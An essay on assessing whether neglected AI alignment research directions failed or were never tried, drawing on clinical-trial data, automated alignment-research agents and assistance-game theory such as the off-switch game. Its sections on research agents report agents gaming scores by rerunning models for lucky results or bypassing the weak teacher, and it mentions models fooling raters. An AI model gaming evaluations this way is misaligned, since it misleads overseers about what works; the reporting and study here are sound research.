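The people who founded a direction usually know it best and have the most to lose by admitting that it failed. If they leave and cite a technical problem, they are giving evidence against their own interest. A departure without a stated reason is much weaker evidence, because research can end for non-scientific reasons. *Exploring scalable assessment methods for terminated trials in ClinicalTrials.gov* covers 367 clinical trials that university medical centres in Germany and California ended early. Of these, 66% ended for non-scientific reasons, such as low enrolment, lack of funding or the departure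 of the lead investigator, and 22% for scientific reasons, such as evidence that the treatment was futile or harmful.

Founders' explanations for abandoning a direction can also mislead you. They may have several reasons and mention only the most respectable one, or they may stop because they expect advanced AI too soon for the work to matter, as MIRI's leaders partly did. A founder's decision to stay is not strong evidence for the idea either, because they would lose some of their reputation by leaving.

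A company with its own large models can test an idea in private and drop it without telling anyone. If several such companies stop working on a direction at about the same time, it is more likely that the idea failed in private tests. This inference requires evidence that they had worked on it, because a company that never tried the idea can't have found that it fails.

Companies may also abandon a research direction for strategic reasons. *The Field of AI Alignment* describes a hypothetical chief executive who wants to win the race to build artificial general intelligence and also needs a safety strategy. If one adviser believes alignment is incompatible with racing and another thinks the two could be compatible, the chief executive has a motive to back the second, whoever is right. So a company's departure from a direction is stronger evidence against it if the direction would have suited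 the company's business.

Poor incentives or missing tools would keep researchers away from a good idea as well as a bad one, but these explanations are easy to invent. One test is to compare the quiet direction with neighbouring ones that have equally little commercial value and equally poor tools. If those attract plenty of papers, incentives and tools don't explain why this one attracts none.

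### Asking insiders separately

Insiders may know of failures that nobody published, but their answers are hard to treat as independent evidence if they have heard each other's. It helps to ask each of them privately which step fails and how they know. People could say "it won't scale" about almost anything, whereas "the judge can't tell which debater is bluffing" describes a particular fault that someone could check.

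Some agreement among reviewers on specific faults is normal, even for good work. Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Can large language models provide useful feedback on research papers?*, measured how often two reviewers of the same paper raised the same point. At ICLR, a machine learning conference, the overlap averaged 35%. It was higher for rejected papers (44%) than for the top 5% of accepted papers (24%).

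That ratio probably overstates how well shared objections identify bad ideas, because the reviewers' complaints helped get the papers rejected. The objections did seem mostly specific to each paper, though. Liang and colleagues also had GPT-4 review the ICLR papers, and its points overlapped with a human reviewer's 39% of the time. When they swapped GPT-4's comments between papers, the overlap fell to 4%.

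Alignment researchers often disagree about whole proposals. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked ten of them to score 135 AI-written proposals for safety experiments. Four researchers individually scored each group of proposals, then discussed them in pairs and revised their scores. Before the discussions, each researcher's preferences agreed with those of the two people in the other pair 53% of the time, which is close to chance.

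After the discussions, agreement reached 68% for preferences held with strong confidence, though that figure comes from only 65 comparisons. Across all levels of confidence, agreement was 49%, so the discussions didn't make the researchers agree in general. They may have helped people recognise which of their own judgements were reliable, which is a reason to ask insiders how confident they are and to give little weight to lukewarm opinions. Baig and colleagues point out that much safety research has no known right answer to compare these judgements with.

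Asking about importance and tractability separately also helps, because a single question about how promising a direction is can hide a difference between the two. For *Expert Survey*, O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025) invited 515 researchers to rate 105 areas of AI reliability and security from 1 to 5, and 53 did so. Tractability meant that an extra $10 million over two years would produce measurable progress. Eight people gave eliciting latent knowledge an average of 4.25 for importance and 3.25 for tractability, so they mostly thought the problem mattered but were less sure that more funding would produce measurable progress.

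Averages can hide disagreement too. Twelve people rated the importance of verifiable and robust AI architectures at 3.9 on average, but with a standard deviation of about 1.6 on a five-point scale. Another 29 areas received too few ratings to analyse, including every area under fairness and privacy. Both subjects are active, so the missing ratings probably reflect who answered more than the areas themselves.

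Many insiders won't answer. *Analysis of the discontinuation and nonpublication of neurooncological randomized clinical trials* describes an attempt to learn why 57 brain cancer and related trials had stopped. For 32 of them, no reason appeared in the registry or a publication. The researchers found email addresses for 24 of the corresponding authors, and two gave a reason. Alignment researchers may be more willing to talk, but those bound by confidentiality agreements are the least likely to answer and may know the most.

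### What an objection rests on

If an objection rests on a test or a proof, you can check whether the result applies to your version of the idea. People often repeat the conclusion without its conditions, as readers of *Perceptrons* did. An objection based on taste gives you less to check, and the expert panels described earlier predicted results no better than chance. Still, a researcher's taste may come from unpublished failed experiments, so it helps to ask what experience it is based on before discounting it.

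An objection based on an obstacle that still holds is a good reason for there to be little work on the direction. If the obstacle has gone, people may not have noticed, or there may be a second obstacle, as there was for neural networks.

### Stopped clinical trials as a test of the method

Independent evidence of promise is the only signal in the table that bears directly on whether the idea would work. The best measurements of such evidence come from drug development. *Refining the impact of genetic evidence on clinical success* (Minikel, Painter and colleagues, 2024) estimates that a drug mechanism is 2.6 times as likely to succeed if human genetic evidence links its target to the disease.

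Researchers can use the same kind of evidence to check the reasons people give for stopping. *Genetic factors associated with reasons for clinical trial stoppage* (Razuvayevskaya, Lopez and colleagues, 2024) did this for 28,561 trials that stopped early. The trials were on ClinicalTrials.gov, a US registry where researchers give their reasons in their own words.

The team trained a language model to classify why trials had stopped, using 3,124 stopped trials that other researchers had sorted by hand and 447 more that had stopped because of COVID-19. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the model scored 0.91 in tests on the same set of trials, and between 0.70 and 0.83 on new ones, depending on who had labelled them. People also sometimes disagreed about the reasons.

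The most common reason for stopping a trial was insufficient enrolment, at 37%. Negative results, such as a lack of efficacy, accounted for 7.6%, and safety problems for 3.4%. Those two add up to 11%, though the paper's discussion gives a combined figure of 12.7%. With either figure, most trials stopped for stated reasons that had little to do with whether the treatment worked.

Razuvayevskaya and colleagues then checked whether genetic evidence linked each drug's target to the disease. They report the results as odds ratios, where a ratio below 1 means that genetic support was less common in that group than in the comparison trials.

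| Group of trials | Odds ratio for genetic support |
|---|---|
| All stopped trials | 0.73 |
| Stopped for negative results | 0.61 |
| Stopped for negative results, cancer only | 0.53 |
| Stopped for negative results, other diseases | 0.75 |
| Stopped because of COVID-19 | no association |

You would expect this pattern if the stated reasons were broadly true. Trials that stopped for negative results tended to have started with weaker evidence, while the pandemic stopped trials regardless of their merit. Evidence from mice was similar, with an odds ratio of 0.70 for negative results.

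Trials that stopped for insufficient enrolment should have resembled the COVID-19 group, but they also had less genetic support than expected. Razuvayevskaya and colleagues suspect that some of these trials stopped partly because people had lost confidence in the treatment, even though the registry lists insufficient enrolment as the reason. Similar explanations in alignment are "we ran out of funding" and "I took another job". Both can be true but omit the doubts that made a funder hesitate or the other job attractive.

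In the same study, the link between negative results and missing genetic support was very unlikely to be due to chance (p = 6 × 10⁻¹⁸), but it is only weak evidence about any one trial. If genetic support is uncommon, the odds ratios roughly equal likelihood ratios. Support would then be about 1.6 times as common among trials stopped by COVID-19 as among those stopped for negative results (1/0.61), and only about 1.2 times as common among stopped trials overall (0.73/0.61).

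Alignment has nothing as standardised as a genetic database, so independent evidence is harder to compare across research directions. That evidence might be a theorem, a result from economics or an unexpected finding from an experiment on something else. It can mislead if the person presenting it went looking for support, and it counts for more if the people who produced it had no interest in the idea.

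### Multiplying the signals

If the signals are independent under each explanation, you can combine them by multiplying their likelihood ratios:

final odds = starting odds × LR₁ × LR₂ × … × LRₙ

The example below compares only two explanations, that people tried an idea and failed without publishing, or that nobody tried it. The earlier worked example gave these probabilities of about 0.25 and 0.49, so the odds of unpublished failure start at roughly 1 to 2. The probabilities below are invented, but most of the ratios are between 2 and 3 because the measured effects above suggest that larger ones would be optimistic.

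| Observation | Chance if people tried and failed | Chance if nobody tried | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| An old workshop programme lists a talk on the idea, but no paper followed | 0.3 | 0.1 | 3 |
| The researcher who proposed the idea has changed topic | 0.6 | 0.3 | 2 |
| Ana says the training signal would be too noisy | 0.5 | 0.2 | 2.5 |
| Ben says the same | 0.5 | 0.2 | 2.5 |
| Chloe says the same | 0.5 | 0.2 | 2.5 |
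| A theorem from another field suggests that the idea should work | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.5 |

The ratios multiply to about 47. With starting odds of 1 to 2, the final odds are about 23 to 1, so the probability of an unpublished failure is 96%. Anyone who accepted this result would probably drop the idea.

### Counting the same evidence twice

If Ana, Ben and Chloe all heard about the noisy training signal from the same person, their three answers amount to one piece of evidence, so only one factor of 2.5 should count. The product then falls from 47 to 7.5, and the probability of failure falls to 79%.

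If that person was the researcher who proposed the idea and changed topic because of the noise, the departure and the objection also share a source. Keeping only the larger of their two ratios gives a product of 3.75 and a 65% probability of failure. On the same observations, the idea is no longer a near-certain dead end and might still deserve a test.

*Honey authenticity*, a paper on how laboratories report tests for adulterated honey, recommends this cautious rule of counting only one of two strongly correlated findings. In its example, treating one finding as three independent findings, each with a ratio of 5, gives a combined ratio of 125 when the correct figure is 5.

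Signals are often partly correlated. If two insiders each have probability a of raising an objection under some explanation, and their answers have correlation ρ, the probability that both raise it is

P(both) = a² + ρ × a(1 − a)

For Ana and Ben, a is 0.5 if people tried and failed, and 0.2 if nobody tried.

| Correlation between their answers | Both object if people tried and failed | Both object if nobody tried | Combined likelihood ratio |
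|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | 0.04 | 6.3 |
| 0.2 | 0.30 | 0.07 | 4.2 |
| 0.5 | 0.375 | 0.12 | 3.1 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 2.5 |

A correlation of 0.5 removes most of the value of Ben's answer. The correlation can also differ between explanations. If people who had tried the idea reached the objection independently, but people who hadn't tried it all repeated a rumour, the combined ratio would be 0.25/0.20, or 1.25, which is lower than the ratio for Ana's answer alone. So even counting the two answers as one signal can overstate the evidence.

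*Multiple tests and multivariable decision rules*, a textbook chapter on medical diagnosis, describes departures from independence as "probably the rule rather than the exception". *A review of methods for the analysis of diagnostic tests* says that studies of each test in isolation don't provide the joint probabilities needed to combine the tests. Even if someone measured all ten signals separately, you couldn't safely multiply the results.

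Many of the signals in the table probably share a source. If the founder wrote most of the papers, activity will also fall when they leave. When a company drops a direction, its former staff may be the insiders who object to it. It therefore helps to record where each piece of evidence came from, group the pieces that trace back to the same person or event, and assign each group one ratio.

### What validation would require

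No one has validated a checklist of these signals on alignment directions. That would require a list of directions that were quiet on some past date, including ones that never revived; a record of the signals as they appeared at the time; and a later verdict on whether each idea worked. Filling in the signals afterwards would be unreliable, because people remember their objections differently once they know the outcome.

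The clinical trial researchers had tens of thousands of records and a measure of promise that did not depend on anyone's opinion of the drug. The 2025 review of alignment lists about 70 agendas, most without a clear outcome. Someone could record the ten observations for each agenda now and check the outcomes in five years, but the sample would be small, and there would still be no verdict on a direction that stayed quiet unless somebody had tested it.

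## Testing a quiet direction directly

The signals in the previous section are indirect evidence about why a direction is quiet. More direct evidence takes more work to get. You can search for the same work under other names, ask the people who did it, publish a request for failed attempts, rerun the best old result, or run a probe, which is a small experiment to test whether the direction deserves more work. These steps are listed roughly from least to most effort, and an early one may make the rest unnecessary.

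### Searching under other names

Work on the Erdős problems shows how much an ordinary search can miss. Thomas Bloom's website lists 1,179 problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős and labels many of them "open". The label roughly means that at least one professional mathematician looked online for a published solution and didn't find one. In *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*, Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026) describe running a Google AI agent in December 2025 on the 700 problems then labeled open. It produced meaningful solutions, complete or partial, to 13, and 8 of those were already in the literature. One answer was an offhand remark in a 1981 paper whose authors seemed unaware that they had solved an Erdős problem.

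The hardest part for the mathematicians was finding out whether a solution was new and whether it answered the intended question. Their count of new solutions fell from nine to five as they checked. Eight out of 700 is only about 1%, but the agent was mainly trying to solve the problems. Scientific American reported that AI tools had helped change the status of about 100 Erdős problems to "solved", mostly by finding existing work.

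Language models are good at finding similar work under other names because they can match a description instead of a keyword. It helps to describe the method without its usual name (its inputs, what the training rewards, and what it is supposed to guarantee) and ask the model which fields have studied something similar.

Some neurons in a network respond to several unrelated things. Machine learning researchers had studied this as "entanglement" since 2012, but AI safety researchers later called it "polysemanticity" and "superposition". According to the forum post *EIS V Blind Spots in AI Safety Interpretability Research*, the safety researchers' early papers barely engaged with the older work. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* reports similar complaints from language processing academics, who say that newcomers to interpretability "reinvent" or "rediscover" existing methods.

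A resemblance between two research problems can also mislead. The same forum post calls detecting deception almost identical to detecting trojans, which are hidden behaviours that a trigger sets off. A commenter replied that deception depends on how a model reasons and doesn't reliably make the model behave very differently. If so, a trojan detector's failure is little evidence about whether deception can be detected.

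Once you have found one relevant paper, you can follow its citations to others, even if they use different terms for the idea. *A comparison of results of empirical studies of supplementary search techniques* (Cooper, Booth and colleagues, 2017) reviewed 35 studies of how medical researchers find work that database searches miss. Following citations seemed especially useful where a subject had no consistent terminology, but it was slow. One team screened 4,161 records to find a single relevant study, and another screened 4,529 to find 76. A language model can now do much of that screening.

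### Asking the people who tried it

If the search turns up an abandoned attempt, the quickest way to learn what happened is to write to the people who made it. Response rates vary widely. *Evaluating the effectiveness, efficiency, cost and value of contacting study authors* reports that 43% of the authors contacted for one medical review replied, compared with 73% and under 8% in two other studies. In one study that Cooper and colleagues reviewed in the same paper, the odds of a reply were 78% lower for articles at least ten years old. In another, everyone who provided data had done so by the third request.

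Researchers interviewed for *Strategies for obtaining unpublished drug trial data* recommended a short, friendly first message that is easy to answer, and a personal connection if you can find one. For an alignment direction, the message could ask:

1. What did you try, on which model, and for how long?
2. What did you expect to see, and what did you see instead?
3. Why did you stop?
4. Who else has tried it?
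5. What result would make you go back to it?

Asking everyone the same questions makes their answers easier to compare. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024), a set of interviews on AI risk, used a standard list of questions. It asked people to imagine that the AI safety community had prevented a catastrophe, and to say what the community had done. You could similarly ask a former researcher to imagine that the direction has worked after all, and to say what somebody did differently. The answer may describe a version of the idea that they never got round to trying.

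The fifth question is more useful with numbers. Ask how likely the person thinks the idea is to work now, how likely they would think it after a particular experiment succeeded, and how likely after it failed. The three answers imply how likely they think the experiment is to succeed:

chance of success = (now − after failure) / (after success − after failure)

Someone who answers 10% now, 40% after a success and 8% after a failure is implying that the experiment has about a 6% chance of succeeding. If they give a much higher chance when asked directly, at least one of the numbers is wrong. If their answers after success and after failure are almost the same, they won't learn much from the experiment, and they may know of a flaw that it doesn't test.

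People with strong opinions may find few experiments that would change their minds. Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes an eight-week project in 2023 with 11 people concerned about AI causing an existential catastrophe and 11 sceptics. They looked for questions, mostly resolving by 2030, whose answers would shift their views. One of the best was whether evaluators would find that AI systems had dangerous abilities, such as copying themselves and avoiding shutdown. The organisers expected the answer to close only about 5% of the gap between the two groups.

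A dispute about one training method should be easier to settle than one about a forecast for 2100. But the project also found that the most informative questions differed between the groups, and that sceptics would respond more to real demonstrations than to theoretical arguments. A single experiment may therefore satisfy one critic of a quiet direction but not another.

Former employees of AI companies are worth asking because they may know things that were never cleared for publication. One told Transformer that OpenAI's review process was an "enormous apparatus" of policy, communications and legal staff, and that it affected which projects people took on. Someone who can't discuss an experiment may still be able to say whether they would advise a student to spend three months on the idea.

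### Publishing a request for failed attempts

A public request can reach people whose attempts left no public record. Replying also takes much less work than writing for the negative-results venues discussed earlier, since a reply can be one paragraph. But a request may turn up little. Cooper and colleagues describe a project in which researchers wrote to 42,000 obstetricians and paediatricians in 18 countries to ask about unpublished trials. They received 453 completed questionnaires, which identified 481 trials. Some investigators left out sound trials of their own, possibly because the results had disappointed them.

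If nobody replies, how much you learn depends on how likely a team that had tried the idea and failed was to answer. In the earlier worked example, an empty search left a 25% probability that three teams had tried the idea and failed. If you then publish a request and hear nothing, that probability falls to 6% if each team had a 43% chance of replying, but only to 21% if each had a 7.5% chance. A request that names the exact method, posted on a forum the likely teams read, is therefore more useful than a general appeal for failures.

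An ongoing public log of attempts can also show how often they succeed. The Decoder's *GPT-5.2 Pro solves another Erdős problem* describes a database of AI attempts on the Erdős problems, of which only 1% to 2% had succeeded at the time. Anyone who had seen only the widely shared successes would have guessed a much higher rate.

### Rerunning the best old result

Before testing a new version of an idea, it helps to reproduce the published result of the most promising old version, using the original model and data. Otherwise, if the new version fails, you won't know whether the idea or your code caused the failure. Once you can reproduce the result, you can change one thing at a time. For instance, you can replace the old model with a current one to test whether the idea needed a more capable model.

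The rerun also needs a strong conventional method as a baseline, because many of the apparent successes in the fluid-flow papers described earlier came from weak baselines.

Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, an Anthropic study from April 2026, started with reruns. They were working on weak-to-strong supervision, in which a weak model teaches a stronger one. It stands in for the problem of people supervising AI systems more capable than themselves. Success is the share of a performance gap that the training recovers:

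performance gap recovered = (student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher)

A result of 0 means the strong model did no better than its teacher, and 1 means it reached the ceiling, which is its score after training on correct answers. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods on a set of human preferences between chat responses. The best method scored 0.23.

### What a failed probe shows

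As with the careful and careless teams described earlier, how much a failure counts depends on the probe's sensitivity, the chance that it would have succeeded if the idea works. Write s for the sensitivity, f for the chance of a false positive, and p for your probability that the idea works before the probe. After a failure, your probability should be

p(1 − s) / [p(1 − s) + (1 − p)(1 − f)]

Suppose p is 0.3, f is 5%, and the probe would detect a working idea 40% of the time. A negative result then lowers the probability that the idea works from 0.3 to 0.18 / (0.18 + 0.665), or 0.21. The table gives the results for other probes.

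| Chance of detecting a working idea | Probability after a failure | Probability after a success |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.27 | 0.63 |
| 40% | 0.21 | 0.77 |
| 60% | 0.15 | 0.84 |
| 90% | 0.04 | 0.89 |

Anyone who thought the idea worth trying at a probability of 0.3 would probably still think so at 0.21, whereas 0.04 is a good reason to stop. A weak probe is therefore a poor way to rule ideas out, but it can still be a reasonable way to look for promising ones, because a success would raise the probability to 0.77.

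Five independent failed probes, each with 40% sensitivity, would lower the probability to about 0.04, the same as one failed probe with 90% sensitivity. But repeated probes are rarely independent. Wen and colleagues found that approaches using reinforcement learning (training by reward) or in-context learning (learning from examples in the prompt) mostly failed on their small models, but might work on more capable ones. Five probes on the same small model could therefore all fail because the model isn't capable enough.

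You can estimate a probe's sensitivity by running the same setup on a method already known to work. If the probe misses an effect about as large as the one you hope for, its failure on the new idea is very little evidence against that idea. You may also find from the training logs that the settings were at fault rather than the idea. In an example from Wen and colleagues, the training updates grow out of control, and fixing the settings might produce a strong result.

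### Nine agents and a performance gap

AI agents can now do much of this work. After the two researchers recovered 0.23 of the gap, Wen and colleagues gave the same problem to nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6. Each agent proposed ideas, wrote code, ran experiments and shared its findings on a forum. After five days and 800 combined hours, the agents' best method recovered 0.97 of the gap. The agents cost about $18,000 in computing and model fees, or $22 per agent-hour.

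The human effort may have cost about as much as the agents'. Two people working eight hours a day for seven days would cost $16,800 at $150 an hour, the rate in a later Anthropic study. But the researchers were tuning existing methods, while the agents had far more hours and could invent new methods. So the comparison shows what each approach delivered for a similar sum, not who is better at research.

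The agents also succeeded in many directions that the researchers had expected to fail, which is further evidence that an expert's quick dismissal of an idea is a poor substitute for testing it.

The results transferred unevenly. *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), Anthropic's summary of the study, says that the best method recovered 0.94 of the gap on mathematics and 0.47 on coding. The second method tested reduced performance on coding. The team then tried one method on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system. The gain was 0.5 points, within the noise. The summary calls this the agents' most effective method, but Wen and colleagues identify it as one that had recovered 0.78 of the gap, not the one that had recovered 0.97.

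That production test was a failed probe that probably wasn't sensitive. The method relied on the larger model's judgements of which answer was better. Wen and colleagues asked for those judgements in only one way, as a forced choice with no reasoning beforehand, and they suspect that this was the problem. They don't report trying the 0.97 method in production, so it may or may not work there.

### Agents compared with 28 researchers

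*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) extended the approach to ten alignment failures, including deception, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and jailbreaks. For each failure, five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 spent up to 48 hours developing training methods for a small model. The agents aimed to improve several safety benchmarks at once, and Chen and colleagues rejected any method that clearly damaged general ability. The agents proposed 1,601 methods in total.

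For comparison, 28 researchers with at least a year's experience in AI safety spent up to eight hours contributing 30 ideas, which covered seven of the ten failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, and took 6.4 hours on average to do so. Model fees are about $4 per agent-hour, so a full 48-hour run with five agents costs at most $960, excluding chips, compared with $1,200 for eight hours of one researcher's time.

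Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct contest between the researchers and the agents. The researchers submitted an idea and couldn't revise it after seeing results, whereas the agents' score was the best of roughly 150 attempts. Taking the best of many noisy scores also exaggerates how good a method is. Still, for all ten failures, the agents' leading methods outperformed the untrained model on a benchmark they had never seen.

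A production-scale test went better than the one in April. Claude Sonnet 5 created training data that brought an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8 to a score of 65% on an automated behavioural audit. The released model, which had Anthropic's full alignment training, scored 72%.

### More attempts, more false positives

When experiments are quick to run, researchers can try many variants of an idea, which makes a false positive more likely. If the idea doesn't work, and each of 20 independent variants has a 5% chance of seeming to succeed, at least one will seem to succeed 64% of the time. If the idea does work, assume that at least one variant would succeed 90% of the time. With a prior probability of 0.3 that the idea works, seeing at least one success raises the probability only to 0.38. If the successful experiment were repeated once on new data, with 90% sensitivity and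 a 5% false-positive rate, a second success would raise the probability to 0.92.

Agents can also create false positives by cheating. In the April study, one agent noticed that the most common answer to a mathematics problem was usually right, and ignored the teacher. In August, monitors flagged 39 of the 1,601 methods. In 26 of those cases, an agent had rerun the same model to try to get a higher score by chance. Chen and colleagues made each agent describe its method in a short paper before seeing any results, so that it couldn't change the explanation afterwards.

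Agents left to themselves also tend to choose popular directions, which is a particular problem when testing quiet ones. In April, agents without assigned starting points soon settled on similar ideas and made much less progress than agents with them. In August, 98% of the methods for sycophancy used one technique from a well-known paper, and 95% of those for power seeking used preference optimisation, a standard way to train a model on pairs of better and worse answers. When Chen and colleagues made two agents propose only methods that a model judged novel, these methods scored at least as well as the usual ones. On the behavioural audit, the novel method did much better for power seeking and worse for sycophancy.

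Someone who wants agents to test a neglected idea will have to assign it to them. If agents never mention the idea during a general search, that is not evidence that it fails.

### Directions with and without a score

Agents need a score to optimize, and many quiet directions don't have one. Anthropic says it chose weak-to-strong supervision because the problem is unusually well suited to automation.

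| Direction | What a test can score | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Reducing jailbreaks or sycophancy | Results on public benchmarks | Whether the improvement survives further training and long tasks |
| Weak-to-strong supervision | Share of the performance gap recovered | Whether people supervising a more capable AI are in a similar position |
| Proving a stated theorem | Whether a computer accepts the proof | Whether the theorem's assumptions fit real systems |
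| Eliciting latent knowledge | No agreed measure | Whether a model's report matches what it knows |
| Failures nobody has yet observed | Nothing | What to look for |

Even a perfect check can confirm a correct answer to the wrong question. In the Erdős project, 63 of the agent's solutions were technically correct, but 50 of them answered a version of the problem that Erdős had not intended. A theorem about alignment could have the same flaw if its definitions don't capture what people care about. This kind of testing is therefore least suited to directions where researchers are still looking for the right definitions.

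People can sometimes give a direction a score by finding a stand-in for the original problem, as researchers did when they replaced the human supervisor with a weak model. Building a good stand-in may take most of the effort, and someone still has to argue that the result applies to the original problem. If no stand-in exists, the steps that take less effort are still available, and a direct test may have to consist of one person spending a few weeks on the smallest checkable claim.

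### A growing backlog of untested ideas

AI has also made it easier to produce ideas. Codreanu, Imas and colleagues surveyed scientists in many disciplines about how they use it (*AI in Science*, 2026). Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* reports that 41% of the 637 respondents said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, and about 44% said their main bottleneck had moved to later stages, such as experiments and data collection. The researchers recruited respondents through online panels, so frequent AI users may be overrepresented. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) names validating AI-generated ideas as the biggest question that research agents raise for policymakers and funders.

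The survey didn't measure the quality of the hypotheses waiting to be tested, but Codreanu told Gamble (2026), in *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science*, that many seemed worth considering. Codreanu also said that computational fields can do all their testing digitally. About half of the respondents said that AI encouraged safer projects in their own work, so a larger backlog doesn't mean that scientists will eventually test the unusual ideas in it.

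When alignment ideas are plentiful, more of them will be quiet because nobody has got to them yet. But an idea that agents could test for a few hundred dollars is less likely to have gone untried than it was in 2024, particularly inside a company with its own models. Wen and colleagues point out that agents record every failed attempt by default, but outsiders can learn from those failures only if the companies publish the logs.

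## Game-theoretic alignment as a worked case

Game-theoretic alignment tries to design the game between people and AI systems so that good behaviour is each player's best strategy. It has no heading of its own in Arb Research's review, and an outsider could easily conclude that hardly anyone works on it. Some of its funders and researchers say much the same. In *The Alignment Project by UK AISI*, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) described the topics it wanted to fund, including game theory, as "areas that we think the AI safety community currently underrates". *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) calls one branch "poorly studied". *Incentive-Aware AI Safety via Strategic Resource Allocation* (Kim, Choo and colleagues, 2026) argues that safety methods often overlook the incentives of the people and institutions involved.

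All of them had an incentive to call game-theoretic alignment overlooked. AISI was looking for applicants, and researchers usually have to argue that their topic deserves more attention. Counting the work done under the field's other names is a better way to test the claim.

### Counting the strands

| Strand | What it involves | Signs of activity |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | AI systems argue before a judge | Several theory papers and experiments in 2026 |
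| Cooperative AI | AI systems, and the people using them, avoid conflict with each other | About 10 staff and 12 outputs under Arb Research's multi-agent heading, and a dedicated foundation |
| Assistance games | An AI system helps a person whose goal it can't see | Six small studies from 2013 to 2024, and a much larger one in 2025 |
| Mechanism and information design | Rules that make honest or safe behaviour pay | At least three grants announced in 2026 |
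| Human–AI bargaining | People and AI systems with different goals reach a settlement | A formal model from 2024 |
| Security games | An overseer decides where to use limited checks | A proposal from 2026 |

Funding for game-theoretic alignment is easier to find than papers on it. The Cooperative AI Foundation gave Ariel Procaccia of Harvard University $233,264 to study how to align AI with a group of people instead of one person. Schmidt Sciences' *Advancing the Fundamental Science of Trustworthy AI* lists a project called "Multi-Agent AI Safety via Dynamic Games".

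The largest sum went to Resolution, a non-profit that members of AISI's alignment team founded with the research group Timaeus. *Resolution (fka Sequent)* names game theory as one of five areas of interest, and *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* reports $108 million in base funding and $52 million that depends on hiring and computing needs. According to *Open Thread 445*, Resolution was approaching 30 staff within a couple of months. But its founders planned to start with only some of the five areas, so the size of the grant doesn't show how much money will go to game theory.

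So the area as a whole is not neglected. Several teams work on debate alone, and the claim of neglect was more accurate in early 2025 than it is now. Almost no one works on some of the other strands, for different reasons.

### How an assistance game works

An assistance game has two players, a person and an AI assistant, who share a goal that only the person knows. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) starts from an older method, in which a robot watches someone act, assumes the behaviour is close to optimal, and infers the goal behind it. The paper identifies two problems with this method. If the person wants coffee, a robot that adopted the same goal would try to get coffee for itself instead of making it for them. And someone who makes coffee as efficiently as possible is a poor teacher, because the robot never sees where the spare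 coffee is.

In their version, the person takes an action a_H and the robot an action a_R in a situation s, and both receive the same reward:

R(s, a_H, a_R; θ)

Here θ describes what the person wants. The person knows θ, and the robot starts with only a probability for each possible value. They share the reward, so the person gains by teaching and the robot gains by learning, and nobody has to program either behaviour.

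In their example, the person makes two office supplies, in any mix of paperclips and staples. The robot then makes either 50 of each or 90 of one kind. A paperclip is worth θ to the person and a staple 1 − θ, and the robot initially considers every θ from 0 to 1 equally likely. Suppose θ is 0.51:

- If she makes what she slightly prefers, she makes two paperclips, worth 1.02. The robot infers only that θ is above 0.5 and makes 90 paperclips, worth 45.9. The total is 46.92.
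- If she makes one of each, worth 1, a robot that expects her to teach infers that she values them about equally. It makes 50 of each, worth 50, for a total of 51.

Two paperclips followed by 90 more are worth 92θ, so she should make two paperclips only if θ is above 51/92, or about 0.55. An expert who ignored the robot would make two paperclips whenever θ was above 0.5. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues used this example to prove that acting optimally in isolation can be a worse strategy than teaching the robot.

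The same researchers applied the idea to shutdown in *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016). A robot is considering an action worth U to a person, but doesn't know U. It can act immediately, switch itself off (worth 0), or propose the action and let her decide. Its incentive to let her decide is

incentive = E[value if she decides] − max(E[U], 0)

Suppose a robot thinks an action has a 70% chance of being worth 10 to a person and a 30% chance of being worth −10. Acting immediately is worth 4 on average. Waiting for her to allow or block the action is worth 7 if she always decides correctly, because she blocks it whenever it would hurt her. The robot's incentive to wait is the difference, 3. "The Off-Switch Game" proves that this incentive is never negative when the person is rational, and is positive whenever the robot thinks the action could be either good or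 bad.

The result is weaker when the human can make mistakes. If she decides wrongly with probability e, waiting is worth 7 − 10e, so acting is better if e exceeds 30%. If the robot is 95% sure that the action is good, it should stop deferring once e exceeds 5%. A robot that is certain of her preferences will defer only if she never errs. The guarantee therefore weakens as the robot learns, and a designer can't rely on it if the robot becomes confident of something false.

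### Two obstacles and an easier alternative

Researchers had trouble building assistants this way because the planning is hard. When two players each have private information, general methods for finding the best joint plan take time that grows doubly exponentially. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues showed that an assistance game reduces to a problem for a single planner, since the person's goal is the only private information. But at each step, the planner has to decide what the person would do under every possible goal. With 3 human actions and 10 goals, there are 3^10, or 59,049, ways to do this, and with 20 goals there are about 3.5 billion.

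In *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018) removed this exponential factor without losing the optimal solution. Their method relies on the person knowing everything the robot knows. It made larger problems solvable, but Laidlaw and colleagues report that every assistance game before theirs had fewer than 20 possible goals.

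The second obstacle was predicting people. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (2019) tested assistants with simulated people who were still learning which of several options gave the highest reward. An assistant with the right model of how they learned helped most of them, but one that assumed they already knew the best option and occasionally chose wrong could leave them worse off than having no assistant.

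Meanwhile, reinforcement learning from human feedback became the standard way to train AI assistants. People compare a model's answers, a second model learns to predict their preferences, and developers train the first model to score well on those predictions. People only supply ratings from outside the task, so developers don't need to plan around a hidden goal or predict what a user will do next. Laidlaw and colleagues point out that a model can earn good ratings by fooling the raters, and that training on single replies discourages it from asking what the user meant.

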